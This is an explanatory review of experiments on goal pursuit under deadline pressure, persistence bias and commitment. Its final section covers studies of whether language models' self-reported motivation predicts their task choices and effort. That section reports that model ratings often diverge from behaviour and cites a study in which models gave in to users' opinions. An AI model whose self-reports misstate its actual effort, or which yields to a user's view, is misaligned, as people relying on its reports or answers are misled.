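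The target required a total effort of 340 per cent of maximum strength. Eight easy squeezes at 35 per cent add up to only 280 per cent, so participants normally had to choose the hard option several times. To make progress less predictable, the researchers moved the bar 25 per cent more or less than the effort warranted. It usually moved more for half of the 30 targets and less for the other half, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of target they had.

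The first study had 30 people in a brain scanner and the second had 15 in an ordinary laboratory. In the third, 40 people did a similar task online, clicking a mouse rapidly instead of squeezing. In the fourth, 30 people chose between coins and progress without any physical effort.

Participants reached 62 to 70 per cent of the targets in the three studies that involved effort, and they chose the hard option more often when deadline pressure was higher. They also tended to choose it after the bar had moved less than expected. Statistical models that combined work and time into a single measure of pressure predicted choices better than models that included them separately.

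Participants in these three studies first made 30 choices with no target to reach. In the scanner study, increasing the difficulty of the hard squeeze made people less likely to choose it when they had no target, but more likely once they had one. The 15-person study did not replicate the increase, as difficulty had no clear effect once people had a target. The online clicking study found a strong increase.

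The researchers compared several explanations, including a simple rule of choosing the hard option until some round and the easy one afterwards. The best model on held-out choices in all three studies was:

value = reward + g × pressure × effort

The number g is a person's sensitivity to pressure. Suppose g is 60, the easy option pays 7 coins for an effort of 0.35, and the hard one pays 4 coins for an effort of 0.70:

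| Deadline pressure | Value of easy option | Value of hard option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.125 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| 0.2 | 11.2 | 12.4 |

As pressure rises, the extra effort becomes worth more than the three coins it costs. Once the bar passes the target, the share of work left is negative, so effort counts against an option again, and participants did go back to avoiding it. In the scanner study, the model predicted 74 per cent of choices correctly.

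In the scanner, activity in the putamen and part of the midcingulate cortex varied with deadline pressure. Earlier studies had linked both regions to decisions about effort. The putamen also responded to the chosen effort in the same way before and after people reached the target. Pisauro and colleagues suggest that the brain may register effort as costly even when people choose as if it were valuable.

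The winning model contains no effort cost, but its win does not establish that the cost of effort disappears under pressure. One rival kept the ordinary cost and added a benefit that grew with pressure, so people could dislike effort and still choose it. The researchers fixed this rival's effort cost and choice randomness at the levels they had estimated from the 30 choices without a target, but they re-estimated the winning model's randomness from the main task. The rival may have lost partly because it was less flexible.

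### Effort or progress?

People might seek effort under pressure because they value exerting themselves, or because they can't make progress without it. The first three studies cannot separate these explanations, since more effort always brought more progress on average. The fourth study removed effort, and people still gave up coins for progress when deadline pressure was high, so wanting progress is enough to produce the pattern. People also returned to easy squeezes after reaching the target, which suggests that they had little wish for effort in itself.

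Pisauro and colleagues leave the question open. A direct test would offer two squeezes that pay the same and move the bar equally far but need different amounts of effort. Under high pressure, someone who wants only progress should choose the easier squeeze, while someone who has come to value effort should choose the harder one.

Fear of losing the coins could also be part of the explanation. In the second-best model overall, people discount each reward by the risk of missing the target, and this was the best model for a few participants. Squeezing hard reduces that risk, so fear of losing the coins and a desire for progress often lead to the same choice.

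The researchers present deadline pressure as an explanation of the goal gradient, the tendency to work harder as a goal gets closer, but the pressure doesn't necessarily rise near the goal. If someone completes exactly an eighth of the work in each round, it stays at 0.125 until the end, because the work left and the time left shrink at the same rate. It rises only for people who fall behind. In the scanner study, participants chose the hard option more often in the first four rounds than in the last four, the opposite of a goal gradient, and the online clicking study found no reliable difference. If people do have a wish to finish what is nearly done, it would have to come from something other than deadline pressure.

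People who chose the hard option more often in the first round tended to reach their targets earlier, with a correlation of −0.73 in the scanner study and −0.42 in the online clicking study. In the clicking study, people who reported more fatigue in daily life were less sensitive to pressure. That correlation, −0.35, comes from one small sample, and the researchers say it needs replicating.

The formula for deadline pressure has no term for the chance of success. If Ruth has ten bars left to learn and one day to do it, the pressure on her is greater than ever, so the formula predicts that she will be keener than ever to practise hard. The multiple-goal pursuit model predicts instead that she will switch to another song, and people in the farming game did turn away from crops under very high pressure. The targets in the grip task were fairly easy to reach, and Pisauro and her co-authors suggest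 future research on what people do after realising that a goal has become unachievable.

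## Persisting with a goal after a better one appears

The multiple-goal pursuit model recalculates the utility of every goal at each moment, so it predicts that people will switch as soon as another goal is worth more. People often switch later than that. Suppose Ruth has learned most of a song for a party when she finds an easier one that she could have ready sooner and her friends would like just as much. If she keeps practising the first song, she shows a *persistence bias*, which means staying with a goal longer than someone following the best available strategy would. Researchers study this bias with games whose exact rules let them work out the best strategy and compare people's choices with it.

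The usual explanation is *sunk cost*, the time, effort or money that someone has already spent and can't get back. It should not affect decisions, but people tend to carry on with projects they have invested in. Ruth can reasonably consider that she already knows most of the first song, because that leaves her less to learn. She makes the sunk-cost error if she carries on only because her evenings of practice would otherwise be wasted.

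In one recent experiment, players lose their progress when they switch goals, and in another they keep it.

### Emptying the net

Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, asked 30 people to fill virtual nets with seafood. On each turn, bars showed how much octopus, crab and fish was on offer, and the player added one of the three to the net. A full net earned 25 pence and a partly filled one earned nothing. The net could hold only one kind of seafood, so a player who switched had to empty it first. The offers drifted slightly from turn to turn, and each had a 10 per cent chance of jumping up and a 10 per cent chance of jumping down. The number of turns was fixed, so players who filled nets faster earned more.

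Suppose Ruth's net holds 40 units and she has caught 24 units of fish when the fish offer falls to 2 units a turn and the crab offer rises to 10. If the offers stay there, she should throw the fish away, because she needs eight more turns to fill the net with fish but only four to fill it with crab.

Holton and colleagues compared four models of how people choose. The first three give these answers for Ruth:

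| Rule | Fish | Crab | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the largest offer | 2 | 10 | Crab |
| Have the fullest net after this turn | 26 | 10 | Fish |
| Fill the largest share of the space left | 2/16 = 0.125 | 10/40 = 0.25 | Crab |

The fourth, a *tree-search* model, simulates many possible futures for the offers using the game's rules for generating them, then picks the option that fills the net in the fewest turns on average. Unlike the third rule, it accounts for the chance that the fish offer will recover. This model comes close to the best possible strategy and predicted the choices of held-out participants better than the simpler rules did.

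People still stayed with their catch longer than the tree-search model would have. To measure by how much, Holton and colleagues fitted each person's choices with the formula

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁x)))

where x is the number of turns that switching would save according to the model. The persistence bias is −β₀/β₁, the saving at which the person is equally likely to stay or switch. If Ruth has β₀ = −3 and β₁ = 1, her bias is three turns. When switching would save one turn, she switches with a probability of 12 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for an unbiased player with the same β₁.

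All 30 participants had a positive bias, which was fairly stable between the two parts of the experiment. Compared with the model, participants became more reluctant to switch as their nets filled up.

The game cannot show why players were reluctant to switch. They may be committed to finishing the net, or they may hate losing 24 units of fish. The tree-search model also uses exact information about how offers change, which players may not have. A player who expects a poor offer to recover sooner than it usually does would stay too long even without being attached to the goal.

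### Attention to the chosen goal

Holton and colleagues looked for signs of commitment outside the decisions. In the second part of the experiment, pictures of the three creatures appeared for half a second before each choice, and participants clicked where they had seen them. They knew their answers would not affect the offers. They were faster and more accurate at locating the creature they were collecting than the other two, and their accuracy for it improved the longer they had been collecting it.

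People who showed a larger accuracy advantage for their current goal also had a larger persistence bias, with a correlation of 0.50. With only 30 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.73. The correlation also doesn't show which led to the other. Narrow attention may make people overlook better options, or people who care more about finishing may pay more attention to what they are collecting.

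A player can switch goals because an alternative has improved, which Holton and colleagues call *temptation*, or because the current offer has collapsed, which they call *frustration*. Both influenced people less as the net filled, but the influence of temptation declined more.

This difference helps to distinguish two ways in which commitment could work. It might add a bonus to the value of the current goal, or it might act as a filter that reduces the value of everything else. Suppose Ruth's current goal and the alternative are both worth 0.6. Either a bonus of 0.2 or a filter that halves the alternative will make her stay, but they differ in how she responds when something changes:

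| Change | True values (current / alternative) | With the bonus | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.6, stay | 0.6 / 0.3, stay |
| Current goal gets worse | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.6, switch | 0.2 / 0.3, switch |
| Alternative gets better | 0.6 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 1.0, switch | 0.6 / 0.5, stay |

A loss of 0.4 in the current goal and a gain of 0.4 in the alternative have the same effect with a bonus, but the gain has less effect with a filter. The fading of temptation therefore fits a filter that gets stronger as the net fills, although people might have a bonus as well.

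### Patients who switched more readily

The participants played the first 300 turns in a brain scanner. Between decisions, brain activity tracked their progress most strongly in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. People whose vmPFC activity tracked progress more closely had a larger persistence bias (a correlation of 0.46) and paid more attention to their current goal (0.48).

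A scan cannot show whether the region causes persistence, so Holton and colleagues also recruited 26 patients with brain damage in various places. Three could not complete or did not understand the task. The researchers searched the brains of the other 23 for places where damage was associated with less persistence, and found only one, in the vmPFC. Five patients had damage there, and in four of them it included the spot the researchers had identified from the scans. Those four had a smaller persistence bias than the other patients and than healthy people of the same age.

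Since most people persist too long in this game, less persistence should help. The five patients filled a net in 0.76 fewer turns on average than the other patients. They were also 0.32 turns faster than the healthy participants, but that difference could easily be due to chance. They did not choose more randomly than the others, so general confusion does not explain their readiness to switch.

The brain damage results are better evidence of a cause than the scans, and brain damage is rarely linked to better decisions. But the results come from four or five people. The better performance is also not a separate finding, because the researchers identified the five by damage in a location linked to low persistence, and persistence wastes turns in this game.

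### Keeping progress after a switch

Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, designed a card game in which players can switch goals without penalty. Players collect cat, hat and car tokens in sets of seven. In each round they choose a card belonging to one of the sets, which yields either a token for that set or nothing. A complete set earns 10 points towards a cash bonus. Tokens from incomplete sets stay on the table, so a player can switch from hats to cars and later resume collecting hats where she left off.

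The chances change after each block of 30 rounds. In one block, for example, a hat card may yield a token 80 per cent of the time, and cat and car cards only 20 per cent. In the next block, a different set becomes the easy one. Players know when a new block starts but have to find out which set is now easy.

Suppose Ruth has five of her seven hats and two cars when a new block begins. Hats now have a 20 per cent chance per round, and cars have an 80 per cent chance. Getting the two hats she still needs would take 2/0.2 = 10 rounds on average, while getting the five cars she still needs would take 5/0.8 = 6.25.

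Aenugu and O'Doherty's forward-looking model turns this into values. With s tokens in hand, a chance p of getting the next one and a discount factor γ, the value of a set is

Q(s) = pγQ(s + 1) + (1 − p)γQ(s)

The first term covers getting a token and the second covers missing. Collecting the two terms in Q(s) gives

Q(s) = Q(s + 1) × pγ / (1 − (1 − p)γ)

If a complete set is worth 1, each missing token therefore multiplies its value by the same fraction. With γ = 0.95, the fraction is 0.19/0.24 = 0.79 for hats and 0.76/0.81 = 0.94 for cars. Two missing hats make that set worth about 0.63, and five missing cars make the other worth about 0.73, so Ruth should switch to cars. If she were missing only one hat, the hats would be worth 0.79 and she should finish them first. (In the experiment the calculation stopped 20 rounds ahead, which lowers these values slightly.)

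The forward-looking model used as the benchmark treats some persistence as justified. It discounts later points, so it sometimes stays with a hard set that is nearly complete. A player who wanted to complete as many sets as possible by the end of the game should instead collect the easy set almost all the time until the last few rounds, because thirty rounds bring an average of 24 tokens from the easy set and 6 from a hard one, and no token is lost.

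People stayed even more often than this. In the first experiment, 44 people played 540 rounds, and in the second, 49 people played 360. In about 40 per cent of rounds, the forward-looking model favoured a set other than the one closest to completion, and in those rounds people more often chose the one closest to completion. They completed fewer sets than the model could have. In the first experiment they did only slightly better than a rule that always chooses the set closest to completion, and in the second they did no better.

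Players also kept returning to the most complete set after leaving it. Someone who merely dislikes switching would have no reason to return. Sunk cost in its usual form cannot explain the pattern either, because leaving a set wasted nothing the player had collected, except perhaps at the end of the game.

### Progress multiplied by speed

To explain this behaviour, Aenugu and O'Doherty borrow the idea of momentum from physics, where it is mass multiplied by velocity. A heavy object is hard to stop even after something starts to slow it down. In their model, the progress already made plays the part of mass, and the learned speed of progress plays the part of velocity:

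Q = v × m + b

Here m is the fraction of the set that is complete, v is the learned speed and b is a correction that lets the value change even when m is zero. After each round, the player updates v and b from a prediction error δ:

δ = γQ(next) − Q(now)

v ← v + αδm

b ← b + αδ

If Ruth gets no token, her progress is unchanged, so Q(next) equals Q(now) and the error is −(1 − γ)Q. With γ = 0.95, the error is only 5 per cent of Q, and the learning rate α shrinks its effect further, so a miss hardly affects her. The forward-looking model instead learns the chance p directly, and each miss lowers its estimate of p by a fraction α of its current value.

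Suppose Ruth collected her five hats while p was 0.8, and that v is 0.8, b is 0 and α is 0.4. If she keeps choosing hats after the change and keeps missing, the two models value the set as follows:

| Misses in a row | Learned p | Forward-looking value | Momentum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

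The columns are on different scales, so only their rates of decline can be compared. After three misses, the forward-looking value has dropped by a third and the momentum value by less than a tenth.

The cars also start with much less momentum than the hats. Even if Ruth has learned the same speed for both, two cars out of seven have a momentum of only 0.8 × 2/7 = 0.23. This can increase only if she collects cars, which she has little reason to do. Under the momentum model, she therefore stays with hats in the situation where she would switch under the forward-looking model.

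The equations imply that momentum could weaken towards the end of a long goal, which is the reverse of the goal gradient. When b is zero, getting a token raises the learned speed only if γ is greater than m/(m + η), where η is the fraction of the goal that one token completes. With γ = 0.95, this holds throughout a set of seven tokens, but in a set of fifty, every success after the twentieth would lower the learned speed slightly. None of the experiments used a set of more than eight tokens, so they did not test this.

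### Separating momentum from its rivals

Aenugu and O'Doherty fitted several other models to the same choices. In one, people look ahead but learn the chances badly. Another, a hybrid, combines looking ahead with a preference for the most complete set. In a third, called TD-persistence, the player ignores progress, learns which cards give rewards most often and tends to stick with them. Every model included a penalty for switching and a habit term that grows each time a player chooses the same set, so any evidence for momentum had to go beyond a tendency to repeat choices.

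The momentum model had the best AIC and BIC scores and predicted held-out choices best. In the first experiment, it fitted 72 per cent of people better than TD-persistence did. In a third experiment, the researchers told 67 people before each block how large the differences were ("80–20", for instance), but not which set was the easy one. The momentum model fitted 58 per cent of them better than TD-persistence did. The other 42 per cent completed more sets than these people did.

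So people rely less on momentum when they know more about what switching could lead to, and some hardly rely on it at all. But even with this information, players chose the most complete set more often than the forward-looking model predicts.

The better scores were not conclusive, because the forward-looking and hybrid models also reproduced the main patterns reasonably well once fitted to people's choices. When all sets need seven tokens, the set with the largest fraction complete also has the fewest tokens missing, so a preference for progress looks the same as a preference for being close to the end.

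A fourth experiment, with 39 people, separated the two by using sets of different sizes. Cats needed four tokens, hats six and cars eight. Someone with two cats and six cars needs two more tokens to complete either set, but has completed half of the cat set and three quarters of the car set. With a learned speed of 0.8 for both, momentum is 0.4 for cats and 0.6 for cars. If the chances per round are equal, a forward-looking player should value the two sets equally.

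The fitted forward-looking and hybrid models predicted that people would favour cats in every kind of block, because that set is the shortest. People did not do this, and the momentum model again had the best scores. However, it did not capture people's tendency to neglect the middle-sized set when the differences in difficulty were small.

Following momentum takes little computation, since a player needs only two learned numbers for each goal and does not have to work through possible futures. Aenugu and O'Doherty simulated versions of the game and found that an agent using momentum did about as well as one that looked ahead when the chances changed gradually, but worse when they reversed suddenly. The chances in the card game reverse every 30 rounds, so people play it under the conditions where momentum does worse.

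### Committing before there is any progress

Momentum depends on progress, but people can become attached to a goal as soon as they choose it. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked 50 students to guide a hungry figure across a grid to either of two restaurants, both equally far from the start, in as few steps as possible. The students knew that each step had a 10 per cent chance of taking the figure off course.

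In the tenth and last round, the researchers controlled the drift. Once the figure first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, they pushed it the opposite way, so that the other restaurant was closer. Of the 50 students, 35 (70 per cent) still went to the restaurant they had first headed for. An artificial agent that chooses steps by their expected reward, with some random noise, never did this in 50 runs of the same round.

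Sunk cost and momentum don't explain this well, because every earlier step had brought the figure closer to both restaurants or to neither, and the drift cancelled the only step that favoured one of them. Students who took longer to reveal their choice were more likely to stick to it, which suggests that deliberating strengthens commitment. However, going on to the original restaurant was a small mistake that took only about two extra steps. The experiment therefore shows that people lean towards a goal they have chosen, but it doesn't show how much they would give up for it.

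Philosophers have long argued that wanting something and intending to do it are different states of mind. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) gives as one reason that the two are subject to different norms. Ruth can sensibly want to spend Saturday evening at the party and also want to spend it at home, but it would be irrational for her to intend both. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention settles such conflicts and then resists reconsideration. In an early artificial intelligence paper from 1990, Cohen and Levesque formalised an intention as a goal that an agent has chosen to pursue persistently.

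Later experiments by Cheng and colleagues found another sign of such commitment. At a crossroads, people tended to take a path that led to a single destination rather than one that kept both destinations open. An agent that only maximises reward has no reason to prefer either path if they are equally long.

Other people make commitment stronger. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues repeated the restaurant experiment. They found that 56 per cent of participants persisted when playing alone, 88 per cent when playing alongside a computer agent they believed was a person, and 92 per cent alongside a real person. Participants tended to avoid the other player's restaurant, even though the instructions said that the players' tasks were independent, so some may have returned to their original choice for that reason. That cannot be the whole explanation, because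 persistence also rose when someone merely sat in the room reading a book.

People may persist with a goal after a better one appears because keeping to their plans makes them easier to work with. *The Compass of Commitment* (2025) describes the hypothesis that a sense of commitment keeps people engaged in joint activities when something more tempting comes along. If so, the habit of persisting, which helps others rely on them, may carry over to tasks where nobody is relying on them.

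### Choosing a goal and pursuing it

In most of the models so far, the same calculation determines which goal a person adopts and whether she keeps it. Randall O'Reilly, in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, argues that people value goals differently before and after choosing them. They compare options cautiously at first, but once they are pursuing a goal, they focus on finishing it and find giving up unpleasant, even if they no longer care much about the outcome.

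O'Reilly uses this to explain procrastination. If people tend to get locked into whatever they start, they should be careful about what they start, and they will often choose a quick, pleasant task over a long, uncertain one. This would explain why someone can put off a task for days and then find it absorbing. *When do we experience effort?* (2026) gives the example of a writer who spends 45 minutes on emails and tea, forces herself to open her manuscript, and then works on it happily all day.

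The psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer based their *Rubicon model* on the division between choosing a goal and pursuing it. They named it after the river that Julius Caesar crossed when he committed himself to civil war. In the model, people weigh their options before committing to a goal, and afterwards they consider only how to carry out their choice. Taken literally, the model cannot explain how people give up a goal.

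*The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) discusses a less rigid form of persistence. A person could keep checking her progress against a stored standard, such as the progress she expected, without comparing her goal with every alternative. Animals seem to do something like this when they look for food. They leave a patch when it yields less than the average they remember for the area.

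For instance, if Ruth expects to learn 0.5 bars of a song an evening, she keeps going while she manages 0.6 and reconsiders when she drops to 0.3. Hearing an easier song doesn't affect this check. The rule therefore predicts the result of the fishing-net task, where people remained more sensitive to a collapse in their current offer than to a better offer elsewhere.

### When stubbornness pays

Calling persistence a bias assumes that the benchmark includes everything that matters to the person. The benchmarks in these games count only points, turns or steps, but Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue that stable goals have three benefits in ordinary life that the games leave out.

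The first is that they save thought. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore other recipes while she shops and concentrate on finding the ingredients. Reconsidering the whole menu in each aisle might occasionally lead to a better dinner, but it would be tiring. This fits the finding that people in the fishing-net task paid less attention to goals they were not pursuing. *The development of commitment*, a study by Zhai, Cheng and colleagues of 50 children aged five and six, provides some further support. Unlike the five-year-olds, the six-year-olds stuck to a chosen goal when a better opportunity appeared, and children who were more committed also had better control of their attention.

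Stable goals can also protect people from their own changing preferences. Suppose an evening on the sofa is worth 10 to Ruth at seven o'clock, and guitar practice is worth 20 at ten o'clock, when she has finished. If she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per hour, at nine in the morning the sofa is worth 10/11 = 0.91 and practice 20/14 = 1.43, so she plans to practise. At seven in the evening, the sofa is worth 10 and practice only 20/4 = 5, so she would choose the sofa if she recalculated. If she sticks to her plan, she gets what she preferred for most of the day.

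This argument applies only when the new option looks better because it is close. In the fishing-net and card games, the alternative really was better and stayed better after the player had thought about it. A habit of not reconsidering protects against switching to options that only look better because they are close, but it also means missing options that really are better. Whether the habit helps overall depends on how often each case occurs, which we can't learn from these games.

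The third benefit of commitment is motivation when a reward is distant or hard to picture. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly take an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in which people play football for exercise or company but want to win once the game starts. Wanting to win guides their actions from moment to moment in a way that wanting to be healthy does not. Similarly, children who spend half an hour building a tower and then knock it over did not want the tower for its own sake, but pursuing it gave them a reason to practise. Here commitment works as a bonus on the current goal rather than a filter on the others.

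All three benefits fit an experiment by Chu and Schulz that the review describes. Adults and children chose between two goals and learned only afterwards what each would require. They tended to keep their first choice even when it turned out to be the more demanding one. Sunk cost cannot explain this, because they had not yet invested anything in that goal.

One weakness in the case for stubborn goals is that almost any excess persistence can be called adaptive if its benefits lie outside the experiment. The review partly answers this by predicting that commitment should be stronger when there are many alternatives, when information about them is hard to get, when people expect temptation, and when the goal serves an abstract value. An experimenter could vary each of these in the card game and see whether people adjust. If they persist just as much when looking at the alternatives takes no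 effort and nothing tempting is likely to appear, it would be right to call their persistence a bias.

Holton and colleagues cite a study in which people who scored higher on apathy, a general lack of motivation, were more likely to continue a sequence of actions after they should have stopped. These people would appear to lack motivation on a questionnaire but might appear to have too much of it in the fishing-net task. Both results could come from the same difficulty in noticing when to change what they are doing.

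## Whether language models report and show motivation

A questionnaire and a behavioural task can give different results for how motivated a person is. Researchers can also compare a large language model's reported motivation with its behaviour. If a user asks a model how motivated it is to write out the chords of a song, it may reply "85 out of 100". That number is useful only if it predicts what the model does, such as which of two tasks it picks or how thorough its answer is.

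In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such ratings predict behaviour, using 1,305 short tasks that included writing a mystery story, solving a quadratic equation and counting from one to a billion. The five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

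### Ratings, choices and effort

Before each task, the model rated its motivation from 1 to 100 and gave a short reason. In a separate session, it rated how interesting and valuable the task was, how eager it was to take on the challenge, how confident it was of completing the task ("mastery") and how much it feared doing badly. It then rated its overall motivation again. After doing a task, it rated how motivated it had been and how motivated it would be to do a similar one.

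Nahum and colleagues measured choice by showing each model 1,500 random pairs of tasks and telling it to pick one and do it. They stopped the output once the model had named its choice. They measured effort by having the models do every task and asking GPT-4o to score the answers from 1 to 7 on seven scales, including quality, completeness, and "effort and engagement". They averaged the seven scores to get an overall performance score. They also counted the tokens (words and pieces of words) in each answer.

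The ratings covered the whole scale. Programming tasks tended to get high ratings and repetitive tasks low ones, and task category explained 68 per cent of the variance. When a model rated the same task twice, the two ratings correlated at 0.88 on average. The models were therefore not answering at random, but a model that repeated how appealing people usually find each kind of task would be just as consistent.

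Ratings before a task correlated with overall performance at 0.33, and ratings after it at 0.41, so the ratings account for 11 to 17 per cent of the variation in performance. The later ratings may correlate more strongly because the model's answer was available when it gave them. The correlation with answer length was only 0.18 to 0.30.

The difference between a model's ratings of two tasks also predicted which one it chose. Nahum and colleagues fitted the softmax rule with the models' ratings in place of values. For GPT-4o, the choice sensitivity β was 0.111, which gives it a 75 per cent chance of choosing a task it rated 10 points higher than the other. For Llama, β was 0.020 and the chance is only 55 per cent. The link was statistically reliable in all five models. Because the ratings and choices came from separate sessions, a model could not simply pick the task it had just rated higher.

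What a model reports in one session does not always predict its behaviour in another. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as turning over cards carefully in a gambling game, and then tested their behaviour. Within one conversation, the average correlation across three kinds of behaviour was 0.40, about the same as in studies of people. Across separate conversations, the link held for some behaviours but largely disappeared for others, such as giving in to a user's opinion. Answers about broad personality traits predicted almost nothing, even within one conversation. Nahum and colleagues asked about specific tasks, which probably helped them find a link.

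### Wanting and being able

Nahum and colleagues applied factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together, to the five detailed ratings. Interest, challenge and value formed a "want" factor. Mastery and fear, with opposite signs, formed an "able" factor. These factors resemble value and expectancy, which expectancy theory multiplies together. If models combined them in the same way, they would give a low rating to a task they could not do, however attractive it was.

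The fitted formula for the overall rating, leaving out its constant, was closer to a sum:

rating = 0.40 × want + 0.24 × able − 0.009 × want × able

If wanting and ability multiplied, wanting would matter more when ability is higher, and the last term would be positive. It is slightly negative, so an extra unit of "want" adds 0.40 when "able" is 0 and 0.391 when "able" is 1. The two could still multiply to some extent without the ratings showing it, because most ratings were already high and had little room to rise.

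The ratings also differ from Atkinson's theory of achievement, in which success is worth more on a harder task. The models' ratings of value and mastery rose together, with a correlation of 0.66. The choice of tasks may explain part of this. The tasks included 169 physical actions, which no chatbot can perform, and 70 requests that a model should refuse for ethical or legal reasons. A model can easily rate such tasks low on everything, which would raise the correlation.

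The "want" factor is also less informative than its name suggests, because asking a model how eager it is to tackle a task as a challenge is almost the same as asking how motivated it is. The correlation of 0.89 between the two answers is therefore unsurprising.

### Ten ways to motivate a model

Nahum and colleagues then put one of ten short messages before each task. Eight were meant to motivate the model. They offered money, competition or a legacy, appealed to a purpose, gave encouragement, induced guilt, or threatened punishment or a loss of money. The money message promised a reward of 1,000 dollars for completing the task. The other two messages were meant to discourage. One called the task meaningless, and the other described it as probably too difficult and added that there was "no point in trying hard". These are the averages across the five models:

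| Message | Rating before the task | Effort score | Overall performance | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 5.56 | 5.41 | 541 |
| Money | 82.4 | 5.42 | 5.22 | 523 |
| Competition | 84.2 | 5.58 | 5.39 | 534 |
| Legacy | 79.2 | 5.20 | 5.15 | 412 |
| Purpose | 85.1 | 5.54 | 5.34 | 549 |
| Encouragement | 83.9 | 5.58 | 5.34 | 521 |
| Guilt | 82.3 | 5.54 | 5.33 | 524 |
| Punishment | 87.4 | 4.96 | 4.87 | 411 |
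| Loss of money | 91.3 | 5.43 | 5.18 | 569 |
| Futility | 68.1 | 5.38 | 5.16 | 465 |
| Meaninglessness | 55.5 | 5.08 | 5.00 | 381 |

All eight motivating messages raised the average rating, but none raised average performance or reliably raised average effort. Both discouraging messages lowered effort in every model. The threat of punishment raised ratings by 12 points but reduced effort more than either discouraging message did.

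Nahum and colleagues caution that averages hide differences between models. For example, encouragement slightly raised GPT-4o's effort score, from 5.83 to 5.97, and competition slightly raised Gemini's performance, from 5.46 to 5.53.

The researchers also compare one result to loss aversion. In all five models, the threat of losing money raised ratings more than the promise of money did. But every model's performance score was lower with the threat than with no message.

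The messages had larger effects on choice. When one of two tasks came with a promise of money, the models picked it 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 62 per cent for a threat of punishment and 12.5 per cent for the futility message. But the effects on choice did not always match the effects on ratings. The threat of punishment raised GPT-4o's average rating from 82 to 96, yet GPT-4o picked the task with the threat only 43 per cent of the time. The promise of money raised Llama's rating only from 68 to 69, but Llama picked the paid task 88 per cent of the time. The futility message slightly raised GPT-4o's rating, but it lowered GPT-4o's effort and made it avoid the task.

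Nahum and colleagues conclude that motivation is a "coherent construct" that organises the models' behaviour. Ratings and behaviour are linked across different tasks, which gives this some support, but the effects of the messages count against it. If each message changed a single underlying motivation that drove ratings, choices and effort, the messages that raised ratings most should also have raised effort most. Across the eight motivating messages in the table, the correlation between rating and effort is about −0.08.

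One possible defence is that the models were already working as hard as they could, so effort could only fall, but the fall has simpler explanations. A model told that there is no point in trying hard may treat this as an instruction and write less. The messages may also be distracting, whatever their content. The study compared them with no message, so it can't separate the effect of a threat from that of any extra sentence. An irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about the weather, would be a better comparison.

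*Social Priors* (2026) describes a cleaner way to vary how much a task matters. The same task comes with different notes, such as that a user needs the result, that someone else will use it, or that no one will read it. None of the notes mentions effort. The model chooses between two tasks and does the one it picked, or declines both.

### Difficulty, human text and the judge's taste

Even the links between ratings and behaviour across tasks may have little to do with motivation, because models might give low ratings to tasks they cannot do and then do them badly. The physical and forbidden tasks make up to 18 per cent of the total. As an invented example, suppose those tasks have an average rating of 30 and an average performance score of 4.7, while the rest average 85 and 5.7. Even if ratings and scores are unrelated within each group, with standard deviations of 10 points and 1 point,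 the correlation across all tasks is 0.32, almost exactly what Nahum and colleagues found.

The study has questions about mastery and fear separate from those about interest, but it does not report how well ratings predict performance among tasks of equal difficulty. A simple check would be to drop the impossible and forbidden tasks and compare the rest at similar levels of past success. If the correlation between ratings and performance disappeared, the ratings would be forecasts of success.

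The ratings might also come from what people have written about such tasks. The models described unappealing tasks with words like "tedious" and "chore" and appealing ones with "fun" and "eager", much as people do. In a survey by Nahum and colleagues, 162 people judged how motivated either a typical person or an AI system would be to do each of 60 tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the judgments about people and 0.39 with those about AI. For example, participants expected people to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter and AI systems not to be, but the models gave this task high ratings.

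Nahum and colleagues leave open whether the ratings come from the original training text or from later training. Comparing a model's ratings before and after instruction training would help. Another test could use activities that nobody has written about. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes similar experiments in which models were told that two invented currencies, the Tenit and the Tanas, were worth exactly the same but that people treated them differently. An experimenter could likewise invent two equally difficult puzzles and tell the model that people find one of them dull. If only the model's rating changed, it would probably be repeating human opinion, but if its choices and effort changed as well, that opinion would also be influencing its behaviour.

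The scoring is another problem because GPT-4o was both a judge and one of the models tested. If it tends to score lively, imaginative writing higher, it may rate creative tasks highly and also score the answers to them highly. Models trained on similar text may do the same. Nahum and colleagues tried Gemini as the judge in preliminary runs and got similar results on average, which is some reassurance. The token counts do not depend on a judge, but they depend heavily on the task, since a story needs more words than an equation.

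GPT-4o's effort scores also correlated at 0.81 with its quality scores. Its instructions reserved the top effort score for exceptionally detailed and thorough answers, so a model could get that score by writing a fuller answer, even if the task was no harder for it. Using tasks with answers that a computer can check would keep the scores from depending on the judge's taste, and the number of times a model retries a failed step would be a better measure of effort.

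### Tests on newer models

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, studied seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus. They had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and used its choices to rank the outcomes. The model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition in which a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's text won. Three other models compared pairs of texts without knowing which outcome was at stake.

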